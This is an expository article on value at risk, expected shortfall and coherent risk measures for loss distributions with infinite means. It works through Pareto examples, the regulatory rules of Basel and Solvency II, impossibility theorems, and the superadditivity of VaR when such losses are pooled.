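# Quantile and range-based risk measures for losses with an infinite mean

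## Loss distributions, infinite means and the usual case for expected shortfall

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Banks, insurers and their supervisors use that number mainly to set capital, the money a firm must hold to absorb bad outcomes without failing. The two main risk measures in practice are value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES). VaR is a quantile, meaning a loss level that the firm will exceed only with a small, chosen probability. ES is the average of the losses in the worst cases. Since the late 1990s most academics in the field have preferred ES, and banking supervisors have largely come to agree.

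The usual preference for expected shortfall (ES) over value at risk (VaR) depends on the often unstated assumption that the loss has a finite mean. For some catastrophic losses, the models that fit the data best have an infinite mean. ES is then infinite too, while VaR remains finite. No firm can hold infinite capital, so anyone who sets capital or insurance cover against such losses must either go back to VaR, with its known faults, or look for another way to weight the quantiles. A regulator who models the harms of artificial intelligence with an infinite mean would face the same choice.

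### Quantiles and averages of quantiles

X denotes the loss over a fixed period, such as a year. Losses are positive and gains are negative, so large losses lie in the right tail. The loss distribution gives the probability that X is at most x, for each amount x. The complement, the exceedance probability P(X > x), is often easier to work with.

VaR at confidence level p is the p-quantile of the loss, which is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most 1 − p. If a bank's one-year VaR at 99% is $10 million, the bank has at most a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million that year. The Basel Committee, the international forum of banking supervisors, describes VaR in its rulebook as "the worst expected loss" at a given confidence level. This is a little misleading, because losses can exceed VaR, and VaR is a quantile rather than an expectation.

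ES at level p is the average of VaR over all levels from p up to 1:

ES_p(X) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from p to 1.

When the loss distribution has no jumps, ES equals the expected loss given that the loss exceeds VaR. ES at 99% is then the average loss in the worst one year in a hundred. VaR and ES depend only on the probability distribution of the loss, not on its cause, a property called law-invariance.

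### How a finite loss can have an infinite mean

The St. Petersburg game is the oldest example of a loss with an infinite mean. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and if that takes n tosses, the house pays 2^n dollars. The house therefore loses $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Tails eventually comes up, so the loss in each game is finite, but the expected loss is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

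A player who cared only about the expected payoff should pay any price to play, but *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) remarks that few people would pay more than $20. Daniel Bernoulli tried to resolve the paradox in 1738 by supposing that people value the logarithm of money. For the house, no entry fee covers the expected payout, but the quantiles of the payout are finite. The chance of paying more than $64 is 1/64, and the chance of paying more than $128 is 1/128, which is below 1%. The VaR at 99% is therefore $128, and the VaR at 99.9% is similarly $1,024.

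The mean is infinite because the probability halves each time the payout doubles, so every possible payout adds one dollar to the mean.

In the Pareto distribution this rate is adjustable. A Pareto loss with minimum 1 has exceedance probability

P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1,

where α > 0 is the tail index. Doubling the loss divides the exceedance probability by 2^α. With α = 1 the probability halves, as in the St. Petersburg game. With α above 1 it falls faster and the mean is finite, equal to α/(α − 1); with α of 1 or less the mean is infinite. Some papers report the reciprocal 1/α instead, so that large values mean heavy tails.

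Even a simple transformation can produce a Pareto variable with an infinite mean. If U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then 1/U is Pareto with α = 1. Extreme value theory also supports using the Pareto form. By a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, if the distribution of a loss's excess over a high threshold approaches a stable shape as the threshold rises, that shape is a generalised Pareto distribution. The heavy-tailed members of this family have power-law tails.

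Take as a standing example a Pareto loss with minimum 1, read as $1 million, and α = 0.8. Setting the exceedance probability equal to 1 − p and solving for x gives

VaR_p = (1 − p)^(−1/0.8) = (1 − p)^(−1.25).

A Pareto loss with a minimum of $1 million and α = 0.8 has an infinite mean, but its value-at-risk (VaR) is finite. It is $42.3 million at the 95% level, $316 million at 99% and $5,623 million at 99.9%. A Pareto loss with the same minimum and α = 1.6 has a mean of $2.67 million, and its VaR at the same levels is $6.5 million, $17.8 million and $75.0 million. Its expected shortfall (ES) at level p, the average of its quantiles above p, is always α/(α − 1) = 2.67 times its VaR, so its ES at 99% is $47.4 million.

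Whether the mean is finite depends on how much the larger losses contribute to it. With α = 1.6, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute $2.0 million to the mean, those between $10 million and $100 million contribute $0.5 million, and those between $100 million and $1 billion contribute $0.13 million. The contributions keep shrinking in this way, and their sum converges. With α = 0.8, the same three bands contribute $2.3 million, $3.7 million and $5.9 million, and each further band contributes more than the one before, so the sum grows without limit.

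Nobody can lose more money than exists, so a real financial loss is bounded and has a finite mean. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models, arguing that they often fit the data better. A finite average in the data does not count against such a model, because every finite sample has one. Benoit Mandelbrot stressed that what matters is whether the average settles down as the sample grows. A modeller can always cap the loss, but then the cap largely determines the mean. In the standing example, a cap of $1 trillion gives a mean loss of $75 million and a cap of $100 trillion gives $195 million, while the VaR at 99% is $316 million with either cap.

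### The four coherence axioms

The usual argument for ES starts from four properties that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed that a sensible measure should have. They called any measure with all four "coherent". For a measure ρ and losses X and Y, the axioms are as follows.

- Monotonicity: if X is no larger than Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A position that never does worse than another should not need more capital.
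- Cash-additivity: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any fixed sum c. A certain extra loss of $1 million should raise the requirement by exactly $1 million. This is what makes ρ an amount of money, because setting aside ρ(X) in cash brings the measured risk to zero.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ > 0. Two copies of the same position do not offset each other at all, so they should need twice the capital of one, and a change of currency should make no difference.
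- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Putting two positions together should not create risk that neither had before.

Positive homogeneity is open to dispute, since a position large enough to move the market when sold may be more than twice as risky as one half its size. Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied later studied convex risk measures, a wider class that does not require it. Most of the argument over VaR, though, has been about subadditivity. If a firm's measured risk could exceed the sum of the measured risks of its parts, the firm could lower its capital requirement by splitting into subsidiaries, without changing what it holds. Its head office also could not control total risk simply by setting a limit for each trading desk, because every desk could stay within its limit while the firm exceeded the total.

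VaR satisfies the first three axioms and fails subadditivity. ES satisfies all four, provided that the losses have finite means.

### Two complaints against value at risk

In *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) name two limitations of VaR relative to ES: it is not coherent, and it is insensitive to tail risk. Both are easy to see in examples with finite-mean losses.

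Consider two independent loans, each of which loses $100 with probability 0.8% and otherwise loses nothing. The chance of a loss on either loan alone is below 1%, so its VaR at 99% is zero. The chance of at least one default across the two is about 1.6%, so the VaR of the pair is $100. A lender who replaces one whole loan with half of each therefore raises the VaR from zero to $50, although most people would call the mixed holding safer. ES, by contrast, is $80 for each loan and about $101 for the pair, well under the sum of $160. Heath, one of the four who proposed the axioms, made this objection to VaR in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*. He said that its use "can discourage diversification" and that it does not let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities.

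How much this matters depends on the losses. Chen and Wang point out that VaR is subadditive at every level from 50% upwards if the losses are jointly normal or, more generally, have an elliptical distribution. A bank whose models are all roughly normal would never meet the problem. It arises when losses are heavy-tailed, strongly skewed or lumpy, as loan defaults are.

The complaint about tail risk applies even when no risks are added together. VaR at 99% stays the same however large the losses in the worst 1% of cases become, so long as they remain above the quantile. Wang (2018), in *Robustness issues on regulatory risk measures*, considers a loss of 100 million with probability one in 10,000, and otherwise nothing. The VaR at 99.9% is zero, while the ES at that level is 10 million. If the loss were a thousand times larger, VaR would still be zero. Wang thinks that ignoring the size of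 such losses may be reasonable for a firm's internal management but "not so much for regulation". The distinction seems right, because a firm's shareholders can lose only their stake, whereas the public bears any losses beyond that.

A VaR limit also gives traders an incentive to take risks that VaR can miss. A trader with a 99% VaR limit can sell insurance against events with a probability below 1% and collect premiums every year without necessarily increasing the measured risk.

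ES also has difficulty with very rare events, because it depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If the true chance in Wang's example were one in 100,000, the ES at 99.9% would be 1 million instead of 10 million. Wang quotes a banker's account, from UK parliamentary papers of 2013, of a stress test at the bank HBOS. An outside adviser had estimated that the event would happen once in 100,000 years, the bank submitted one in 10,000, and it happened a year and a half later. The complaint about VaR therefore shows that it omits something important, but not that ES measures the omitted part accurately.

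Academics also had a more practical reason to like ES. In 2000, Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed that minimising a portfolio's ES is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve reliably. Later research, however, found ES harder to check against outcomes and more sensitive to errors in the data.

### Which measure the rules use

Banking supervisors moved from VaR to ES after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In May 2012 the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with ES in the capital rules for market risk, the risk of losses from price movements on what a bank holds for trading. The second consultation paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), justified the change by citing several weaknesses of VaR, "including its inability to capture 'tail risk'". It also faulted the existing VaR calculation for encouraging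 banks to take on tail risk. The Committee adopted the change in January 2016 and kept it in a revised standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*.

The stated reason was the neglect of tail losses, not the failure of subadditivity. The supervisors were wary of diversification, warning in 2013 that its benefits can disappear in times of stress, and the present rules reflect this. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, a bank computes ES daily at the 97.5% level, calibrated to a period of market stress, for the whole portfolio and for each broad class of risk, such as interest rates or equities. The bank's requirement gives equal weight to the whole-portfolio figure and the sum of the separate ones. Diversification across classes therefore lowers the requirement by only half as much as it would if the whole-portfolio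 figure were used alone, even though ES is subadditive.

ES at 97.5% replaced VaR at 99%. For a normal distribution the two are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. But for the Pareto loss with α = 1.6, ES at 97.5% is 26.7 and VaR at 99% is 17.8, so the switch raises the requirement by half.

The Basel rules still use VaR for the risk that a borrower or issuer defaults. The 2022 text of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to calculate it at 99.9% over one year. European insurers use VaR throughout. Article 101 of the Solvency II directive, which the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, publishes as *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets required capital at the VaR of an insurer's own funds at 99.5% over one year, enough for the insurer to survive all but one year in two hundred. The Swiss Solvency Test instead uses ES,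 at the 99% level.

Applying each regime's measure to the two Pareto losses, and ignoring differences in time horizon and the adjustments for stress, gives these figures in millions of dollars:

| Rule | Measure | Loss with α = 1.6 | Loss with α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, market risk | ES at 97.5% | 26.7 | infinite |
| Basel, default risk | VaR at 99.9% | 75.0 | 5,623 |
| Solvency II | VaR at 99.5% | 27.4 | 752 |
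| Swiss Solvency Test | ES at 99% | 47.4 | infinite |

With α = 1.6, the four rules differ by a factor of less than three, and a supervisor could reasonably argue for any of them. With α = 0.8, two of them give no usable requirement. Supervisors who have chosen ES could realistically face this problem. Chen and Wang report that a standard document for the Swiss test gives a default tail index of exactly 1 for some aircraft insurance. At that value, a Pareto loss has infinite ES unless it is capped.

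## Why expected shortfall and every coherent law-invariant measure become infinite

When a loss has an infinite mean, its highest quantiles rise too steeply to have a finite average, so its ES is infinite. Every other coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of the loss is also infinite.

### From one quantile to an average of quantiles

VaR exists for every loss, with or without a finite mean. The loss X is finite in every outcome, so P(X ≤ x) approaches 1 as x grows. For every p below 1, it is therefore at least p at some finite x.

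ES requires an integral. For a Pareto loss with minimum 1, the quantile at level u is (1 − u)^(−1/α). Writing s for the exceedance probability 1 − u gives

ES_p = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ s^(−1/α) ds, with s running from 0 to 1 − p.

If α is above 1, the integral equals α/(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(1 − 1/α). Dividing by 1 − p leaves

ES_p = α/(α − 1) × VaR_p.

The multiplier is 11 at α = 1.1 and 101 at α = 1.01. At α = 1 the integrand is 1/s, which has an infinite integral near zero. When α is below 1, the integrand rises even faster as s approaches zero, so the integral is again infinite.

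VaR changes smoothly over the same range. With a minimum loss of $1 million, VaR at 99% is $66 million at α = 1.1, $96 million at α = 1.01 and $100 million at α = 1, while ES at 99% goes from $724 million to $9.65 billion to infinity. The difference matters because nobody knows α to two decimal places. Chen and Wang cite estimates of α for earthquake losses from 0.6 to 1.5. ES is three times VaR at α = 1.5 and infinite when α is at or below 1, which covers nearly half of that range.

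A supervisor cannot make ES finite by raising the confidence level p. The integral from 99% to 1 is the integral from 99% to 99.9% plus the integral from 99.9% to 1. The first part is finite because every quantile in it is at most the VaR at 99.9%, so the second part must be infinite. The same split works at 99.99% and at any higher level. Lowering p does not help either. Huang and Wang (2024) note in *Coherent risk measures and uniform integrability* that ES is finite exactly when the positive part of the loss, which counts gains as zero, has a finite mean, and this condition does not depend on p.

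ES can be infinite for ordinary financial positions as well as for catastrophe losses. The buyer of a share can lose at most its price, but a short seller, who borrows the share, sells it and must buy it back later, loses more the higher the price goes. Bamberg and Neuhierl (2010), in *On the non-existence of conditional value-at-risk under heavy tails and short sales*, point out that ES cannot be finite when short positions are combined with heavy tails. An analyst can create this problem by accident when fitting a Student t distribution to log returns. The logarithm of the share price then has a power-law tail, so the price itself has an infinite mean whatever the value of α.

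### What the software reports

An analyst who doesn't know that ES is infinite for these losses may not discover it from an estimate. To estimate ES at 99% from 10,000 recorded or simulated losses, a program averages the largest 100, and that average is always finite.

The sample ES has no finite value to converge to. Chen and Wang recall that for independent draws from a loss with an infinite mean, the sample average tends to infinity with probability one. The average of the worst 1% does the same. The table below gives the ES at 99% that a typical sample would produce for the two Pareto losses with a minimum of $1 million. Each ranked loss, from the largest down, is set at its median for the given sample size, so the results don't depend on a single random run. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

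| Losses in the sample | Sample ES, α = 1.6 | Share due to the largest loss | Sample ES, α = 0.8 | Share due to the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.8 | 26% | 1,772 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 42.4 | 9% | 4,127 | 38% |
| 1 million | 46.5 | 1.5% | 15,784 | 32% |
| 100 million | 47.3 | 0.3% | 52,648 | 30% |
| True value | 47.4 | | infinite | |

With α = 1.6, the estimate settles near 47.4 and the largest loss's contribution gradually becomes negligible. With α = 0.8, the estimate more than triples with each hundredfold increase in sample size from 10,000, and the largest loss always accounts for close to a third of it. In large samples, this estimate grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), which here is the fourth root of the sample size. The 99% VaR estimated from the same data stays close to $316 million in every row.

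Samples also vary widely around these typical values. In about one sample in ten, the largest loss is more than ten times its median. For 10,000 draws with α = 0.8, a loss that large is enough by itself to raise the estimated ES above $15.8 billion, compared with a typical $4.1 billion.

For a supervisor, the dependence on sample size may be worse than the scatter. If two firms had identical risks but one simulated 10,000 years and the other a million, the first would hold about a quarter as much capital as the second. A firm that relied on its own loss records would tend to see its requirement rise as the records lengthened, even if its business did not change.

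ES can be hard to estimate even when the mean is finite. Brunner, Piacenza and colleagues show in *Fat tails, expected shortfall and the Monte Carlo method* that Monte Carlo estimation, which averages over many random simulations, can converge extremely badly for ES when tails are heavy. For a Pareto loss with α = 1.1, ES at 99% is finite, at $724 million, but the typical error of a simulated estimate shrinks only in inverse proportion to the eleventh root of the number of draws. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred billion times as many draws.

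So a finite ES in a risk report is not evidence that the model's ES is finite. The analyst has to look at the tail index, or at least repeat the calculation with samples of very different sizes. Analysts often check a fitted tail by plotting the average excess over a rising threshold and looking for a straight line. Chen and Wang warn that this plot fails when the mean is infinite, because the average excess it is meant to estimate does not exist.

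### Why no other coherent measure escapes

Suppose a regulator replaces ES with another coherent, law-invariant measure ρ. Any such measure is at least as large as the mean, and a small example illustrates most of the proof.

A loss is $0 on event A, $3 million on B and $9 million on C, and the three events are equally likely, so its mean is $4 million. Rotating the amounts gives a second loss of $3 million on A, $9 million on B and $0 on C, and rotating them again gives a third of $9 million on A, $0 on B and $3 million on C. All three losses have the same distribution, so a law-invariant ρ gives them the same value. Their sum is always $12 million, and by cash-additivity a certain loss of $12 million has a risk of $12 million. By subadditivity, this is at most the sum of the three equal risks, so each risk is at least $4 million, the mean.

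The same rotation works for N equally likely amounts if the probability space contains N equally likely events. An atomless space, in which every event of positive probability can be split into smaller ones, contains them for every N. Any model with a continuously distributed variable is atomless. For a general bounded loss, we sort the outcomes by size into N equally likely slices and replace the loss in each slice by its smallest value there. The new loss is never larger than the original, so by monotonicity its measured risk is no larger, and its mean approaches the original mean as N grows. Hence ρ(X) ≥ E[X] for every bounded X.

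An infinite-mean loss is not bounded, but the loss capped at n is. For a non-negative X,

ρ(X) ≥ ρ(min(X, n)) ≥ E[min(X, n)].

The left-hand inequality follows from monotonicity, and the right-hand one is the bound just proved. Both hold for every n, and the mean of the capped loss grows without limit as n increases, so ρ(X) is infinite.

For the Pareto loss with α = 0.8 and a minimum of $1 million, the mean of the loss capped at $n million is $(5n^0.2 − 4) million. This lower bound grows so slowly that the cap must reach about $326 quadrillion for the bound to pass $1 billion. The measures are therefore infinite because the model includes losses larger than anyone could pay, which gives some support to the objection that real losses are bounded. That is an objection to the model, however, and under the model no law-invariant coherent measure is finite.

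The proof uses positive homogeneity only to ensure that a loss of zero has zero measured risk. Convexity means that the measured risk of a weighted average of losses is at most the same weighted average of their measured risks. If we drop positive homogeneity but keep convexity, the rotation still works with the average of the rotated losses in place of their sum. The law-invariant convex measures of Föllmer and Schied are therefore infinite too.

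*Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2000) shows that, on atomless spaces, ES is the smallest law-invariant coherent measure that never falls below VaR and satisfies a mild continuity condition. A regulator who wants the smallest correction to VaR that meets these conditions would therefore use ES, which is infinite for a loss with an infinite mean.

Replacing VaR with a convex measure that never exceeds it fails for a different reason. Filipović and Svindland (2008) show in *Convex Risk Measures Beyond Bounded Risks* that no useful convex function lies at or below VaR everywhere, and they therefore advise against using VaR at all. Suppose exactly one of 200 equally likely events will occur, and each event has its own loss, which is $200 billion if that event occurs and zero otherwise. Each loss has a probability of only 0.5%, so its VaR at 99% is zero. The average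 of the 200 losses is $1 billion whichever event occurs, and a convex measure that never exceeded VaR would have to assign no capital to that certain loss. The argument applies even to bounded losses, so it does not depend on infinite means.

### What the published theorems assume

The literature contains several results of this kind, which are easy to confuse. They differ in their assumptions and in the losses they cover.

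Delbaen proves in the same 2002 paper, without assuming law invariance, that on an atomless space no coherent measure takes a finite value for every possible loss. His proof uses classical theorems of functional analysis, but a halving argument gives the idea. If a finite coherent ρ existed, there would be a linear pricing rule f that never exceeds ρ, never puts a negative price on a non-negative loss, and prices a certain loss of $1 at $1. If we split the outcomes into two halves of equal probability, then for at least one half, a $1 loss confined to it must have a price of at least 50 cents. We keep that half and repeat. After n steps we have an event with probability 2^(−n) on which a $1 loss has a price of at least 2^(−n) dollars. We can then build a loss by adding n × 2^n dollars on the nth event, for every n. This loss is finite with probability 1, because almost every outcome lies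 in only finitely many of the nested events. But its price must be at least n dollars for every n, so f cannot give it a finite price.

The loss in this argument resembles a St. Petersburg payout, since the amount slightly more than doubles each time the probability halves. The theorem guarantees only that some loss receives an infinite value, and that loss can depend on ρ. VaR is finite for every loss and satisfies the other three axioms, so the theorem also implies that VaR is not subadditive.

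Delbaen's later paper, *Risk Measures for Non-Integrable Random Variables* (2009), shows that if the losses a firm wants to measure form a solid, rearrangement-invariant collection, a risk measure can be finite for all of them only if each has a finite mean. Solid means that a collection containing a loss also contains every loss of smaller absolute size, and rearrangement-invariant means that it also contains every loss with the same distribution. If such a collection includes Cauchy-distributed losses, whose tail index is 1, any risk measure defined on it must be infinite for some of its losses.

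*The Canonical Model Space for Law-invariant Convex Risk Measures is L1* (Filipović and Svindland, 2008) concerns L1, the set of losses with a finite mean. Its theorem starts with a measure that is defined only for bounded losses and is law-invariant, convex and closed, where closedness is a continuity condition. Such a measure extends to L1 in exactly one way that keeps all three properties. The theorem assumes a standard probability space, which is atomless and satisfies a further technical condition. Chen and Wang cite the published version when they write that convex measures are infinite for infinite-mean losses. That conclusion follows from the comparison with the mean, since the theorem does not cover such losses. The theorem explains why L1 is the natural place for the theory to stop.

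A finite mean is necessary for a coherent law-invariant measure to be finite, but not always sufficient. The largest possible loss is such a measure, and it is infinite for any unbounded loss, including a normally distributed one. A finite mean is enough for ES, because the ES of a non-negative loss is at most its mean divided by 1 − p.

### Ways to keep coherence, and their price

One response is to accept infinite values, as Delbaen does by letting coherent measures equal plus infinity. The measure is the amount of capital that would make a position acceptable, so an infinite value means that no amount would. Delbaen describes this as "something like a risk that cannot be insured". He excludes minus infinity because it would mean that a firm could withdraw any amount of capital without endangering itself.

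The reading is consistent, and it may be useful to a regulator deciding whether to license an activity. But it makes a very crude capital rule. By positive homogeneity, an insurer that takes a millionth of an infinite-mean loss has the same infinite requirement as one that takes all of it. An infinite requirement on one line of business also makes the whole firm's requirement infinite, unless something else the firm holds offsets the loss. Chen and Wang report a study by Moscadelli of banks' operational losses (losses from failures such as fraud and faulty systems), in which six of eight business lines had an estimated α below 1. Taken literally, those estimates would make any bank active in one of the six lines unacceptable at any level of capital. Some risks also cannot be declined, such as a government's exposure to earthquakes.

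A risk measure also cannot rank two losses if it is infinite for both. Chen and Wang propose comparing such losses by integrating the difference between their quantiles, which avoids subtracting infinity from infinity. The idea comes from the overtaking criterion in the economics of optimal growth. Under this criterion, a Pareto loss with α = 0.8 and a minimum of $2 million ranks as worse than one with the same α and a minimum of $1 million, because its quantiles are larger at every level, even though both have infinite ES. The criterion does not determine how much capital a supervisor should require.

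Another response is to drop law invariance. Under the mild continuity condition mentioned above, every coherent measure is the largest expected loss over some collection of probability distributions on the outcomes, which can be thought of as scenarios. Artzner and colleagues stressed that scenario-based methods are a universal way to produce coherent measures. If the regulator picks finitely many scenarios and the loss has a finite mean under each, the measure is finite for that loss.

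The scenarios that ES uses are all the distributions that multiply the probability of any event by at most 1/(1 − p), which is 100 at the 99% level. They include the fitted distribution itself, whose mean is infinite, so the regulator must leave it out to get a finite answer. Suppose the data give α = 0.8 and the regulator uses two scenarios, one with α = 1.6 and one with α = 1.3. The requirement is then the larger of the two means, $4.33 million, for a loss that exceeds $316 million once in a hundred years on average under the fitted model. Harsher scenarios would give a higher figure, but it would depend on the choice of scenarios at least as much as on the data.

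Two losses with the same distribution could also receive different requirements, depending on which events cause them. This is not necessarily a fault, since a supervisor may well care whether a loss arrives in a recession, but the rule then needs a model of causes as well as a loss distribution. There is also no natural choice of measure, because Delbaen shows that without law invariance there is no smallest coherent measure above VaR. His impossibility theorem applies here too, so some loss on an atomless space will have an infinite value whatever collection of scenarios the regulator fixes in advance.

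Balbás, Blanco and Garrido (2014) argue in *Measuring Risk When Expected Losses Are Unbounded* that a firm usually faces only a few infinite-mean risks, perhaps just one, so it does not need a measure that works for all of them. Their measure covers finite-mean losses, a finite list of specific infinite-mean losses, and all combinations of the two. It can assign each listed loss its VaR while still assigning finite-mean losses their ES.

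To measure the combinations, the construction replaces each named loss with a stand-in. In the simplest version, the stand-in is a finite-mean loss whose ES equals the VaR of the named loss, with a matching condition when both signs are reversed. A portfolio containing half of the named loss is then assigned the ES of the same portfolio with half of the stand-in instead. The resulting measure is continuous, subadditive, positively homogeneous and cash-additive. Delbaen's 2009 theorem does not apply because the collection of losses is neither solid nor rearrangement-invariant. For example, an independent copy of a named loss is not in the collection unless it is added to the list.

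The stand-in is not unique, so two firms could follow the method correctly and report different figures for the same portfolio. A more serious problem is that Balbás and colleagues do not list monotonicity among the properties they preserve, and the Pareto loss with α = 0.8 shows that it fails. Under the extension, the measured risk of this loss is its VaR at 99%, which is $316 million. If an insurer caps the same loss at $1 billion with a policy limit, the capped loss has a finite mean, so its measured risk is its ES, which is $726 million. Removing the limit would therefore cut the insurer's requirement by more than half, even though the uncapped loss is never smaller and sometimes far larger.

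Replacing this extension with another finite one would not solve the problem. If a measure is monotone and agrees with ES on finite-mean losses, its value for an infinite-mean loss is at least the ES of that loss capped at n, for every n. Those values grow without limit, so the measure must be infinite. The extension may still be convenient for optimising a portfolio, which was part of the reason for proposing it, but it is hard to recommend as a capital rule because it rewards firms for removing limits on their losses.

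### The argument for going back to value at risk

These results give a regulator a reason to reverse the usual preference. Balbás and colleagues note that several authors have proposed VaR for losses whose tails are too heavy for any subadditive measure. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The best available model of the loss has an infinite mean.
2. A capital rule must produce a finite amount.
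3. ES, like every other law-invariant coherent measure, is infinite for such a loss.
4. VaR is finite for such a loss.
5. Therefore the capital rule should use VaR.

Evidence about losses can undermine step 1, but not steps 3 and 4, which are mathematical. In the operational-loss data that Chen and Wang describe, six of the eight estimates of α were below 1, but only two were significantly so at the 95% level. The data for the other four were compatible with a finite mean. A regulator can also reject an infinite mean because wealth is finite and use the ES of a capped loss, but the result then depends on the cap.

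Whether step 2 holds depends on what the rule is for. If it is used to decide whether a firm may carry on an activity at all, an infinite value makes sense as an answer, and so does refusing to express the risk as an amount of capital. If the activity will go ahead anyway, somebody has to decide how much money to set aside, and step 2 is hard to deny.

The weakest part of the argument is the move from step 4 to the conclusion in step 5. Being finite is a very low standard, which even a rule requiring $10 million from every firm would meet. So would an average of quantiles that stops at some level below 1, as range value at risk does, or VaR at a higher level than the regulator first had in mind. The conclusion also requires the premise that VaR is better than these alternatives, which depends on how accurately each can be estimated, what happens when a firm adds several such losses together,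 and how much of the tail each leaves out. The old complaint that VaR ignores tail risk is also more serious here than in the finite-mean case, since VaR is finite only because it ignores the size of the losses that make the mean infinite.

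## Adding infinite-mean losses together

For independent Pareto losses with α of 1 or less, VaR is superadditive at every confidence level, meaning that the VaR of the sum is at least the sum of the VaRs. Pooling these losses makes large losses more likely, so the old objection that VaR can be higher for a pooled portfolio than for its parts combined does not count against it here.

### Two losses with α = 1/2

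Let X₁ and X₂ be independent Pareto losses with minimum 1 and α = 1/2. Each exceeds x with probability 1/√x, so each has a VaR of 10,000 at the 99% level. Their sum exceeds t if X₁ exceeds t − 1, or if X₁ takes some smaller value x and X₂ exceeds t − x. Adding these probabilities gives, for t ≥ 2,

P(X₁ + X₂ > t) = 1/√(t − 1) + ∫ ½ x^(−3/2) (t − x)^(−1/2) dx = 2√(t − 1)/t,

with x running from 1 to t − 1. Setting the result equal to 0.01 and squaring gives t² − 40,000t + 40,000 = 0, whose larger root is about 39,999. The VaR of the sum is therefore 39,999, while the two separate VaRs add up to 20,000. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, credit a 2002 paper by Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann with an explicit formula for this case.

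The VaR of the sum exceeds the sum of the VaRs at every level p between 0 and 1, not only at 99%. The ratio of the two is 1 + √(1 − (1 − p)²), which is 1.87 at the 50% level and approaches 2 as p approaches 1.

If two insurers each face one of these losses and agree to share both equally, each pays less when its own loss occurs but also pays when the other's does. For half of one loss to exceed 10,000, the whole loss must exceed 20,000, which has a probability of 0.71% instead of 1%. Either loss could do this, so the chance that an insurer pays more than 10,000 rises to about 1.41%. With α = 1.6, doubling the threshold would cut the probability to a third, and having two losses would raise it only to two thirds of the original. In general, equal sharing between two insurers multiplies the probability of a very large payment by about 2^(1 − α), which is above 1 exactly when α is below 1.

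A very large total of n independent losses usually consists almost entirely of one of them. For large t, the sum therefore exceeds t with probability close to n × t^(−α), and its VaR is close to n^(1/α) times the VaR of one loss. Dividing by n gives the limiting ratio of the pooled VaR to the sum of the separate VaRs:

n^(1/α − 1).

For α = 0.8, the limiting ratio is 1.19 for two losses and 1.78 for ten. The ratios at the 99% level are slightly higher, at 1.20 and 1.82, because the smaller losses also contribute to the total. For α = 1.6, the limits are 0.77 and 0.42, so pooling reduces VaR at high levels.

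### From stable laws to every confidence level

Economists noticed the effect in the 1960s, in work on stable distributions. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent copies has the same shape as one copy, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The sum of n copies has n^(1/α) times the scale of one copy, so the average has exactly n^(1/α − 1) times that scale. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (Liu and Mao, 2026) cites a 1965 paper by Eugene Fama as an early result. According to Chen and Wang, Fama and Merton Miller showed in 1972 that the average of infinite-mean stable variables becomes more dispersed as their number grows.

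Pooling variables that are symmetric around zero makes large gains more likely as well as large losses, so more dispersion is not quite the same as more loss. Rustam Ibragimov showed in 2005 that pooling nonnegative stable losses with an infinite mean raises the probability of exceeding any given amount. In 2009 he showed that pooling symmetric stable losses with α below 1 raises VaR only at levels above 50% and lowers it at levels below 50%.

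Few loss models are exactly stable, so other researchers looked for a result that depended only on the tail. They assumed losses are regularly varying, meaning the exceedance probability is x^(−α) times a factor, such as a logarithm, that hardly changes when a large x doubles. For independent losses with the same regularly varying distribution and α below 1, the ratio of the pooled VaR to the sum of the VaRs tends to a limit above 1 as p approaches 1. Researchers have extended this result to some kinds of dependent losses. However, it doesn't guarantee that the ratio is above 1 at any particular level a regulator might use, such as 99%.

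Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that any weighted average of independent Pareto losses with a common α of 1 or less has a larger VaR than a single loss at every level. Equivalently, the average is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum, a relation economists call first-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who judges losses by their exceedance probabilities should therefore prefer the single loss. Chen and colleagues call the difference in risk a diversification penalty.

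The proof is short for two losses with α = 1 and equal weights. Each loss is at least 1, so their average is at least x whenever either of them is at least 2x − 1. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

Suppose two independent losses are each at least 1, and each exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x. Their average exceeds x whenever at least one of them exceeds 2x − 1, which happens with probability (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)². This probability is larger than 1/x because x(4x − 3) is larger than (2x − 1)² by x − 1, so the average is more likely to exceed x than a single loss is. A similar argument works for unequal weights, and induction extends the result to more losses.

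A Pareto loss with a smaller α can be obtained by raising one with α = 1 to the power 1/α. This transformation is convex, so the average of the transformed losses is at least the transform of the original losses' average, and the inequality carries over. The same step works for any increasing convex function, so the theorem also covers generalised Pareto losses with an infinite mean. Chen and colleagues also allow some negative dependence, in which a small value of one loss makes small values of the others less likely. Another version covers catastrophe losses, each of which is zero unless a rare event triggers it.

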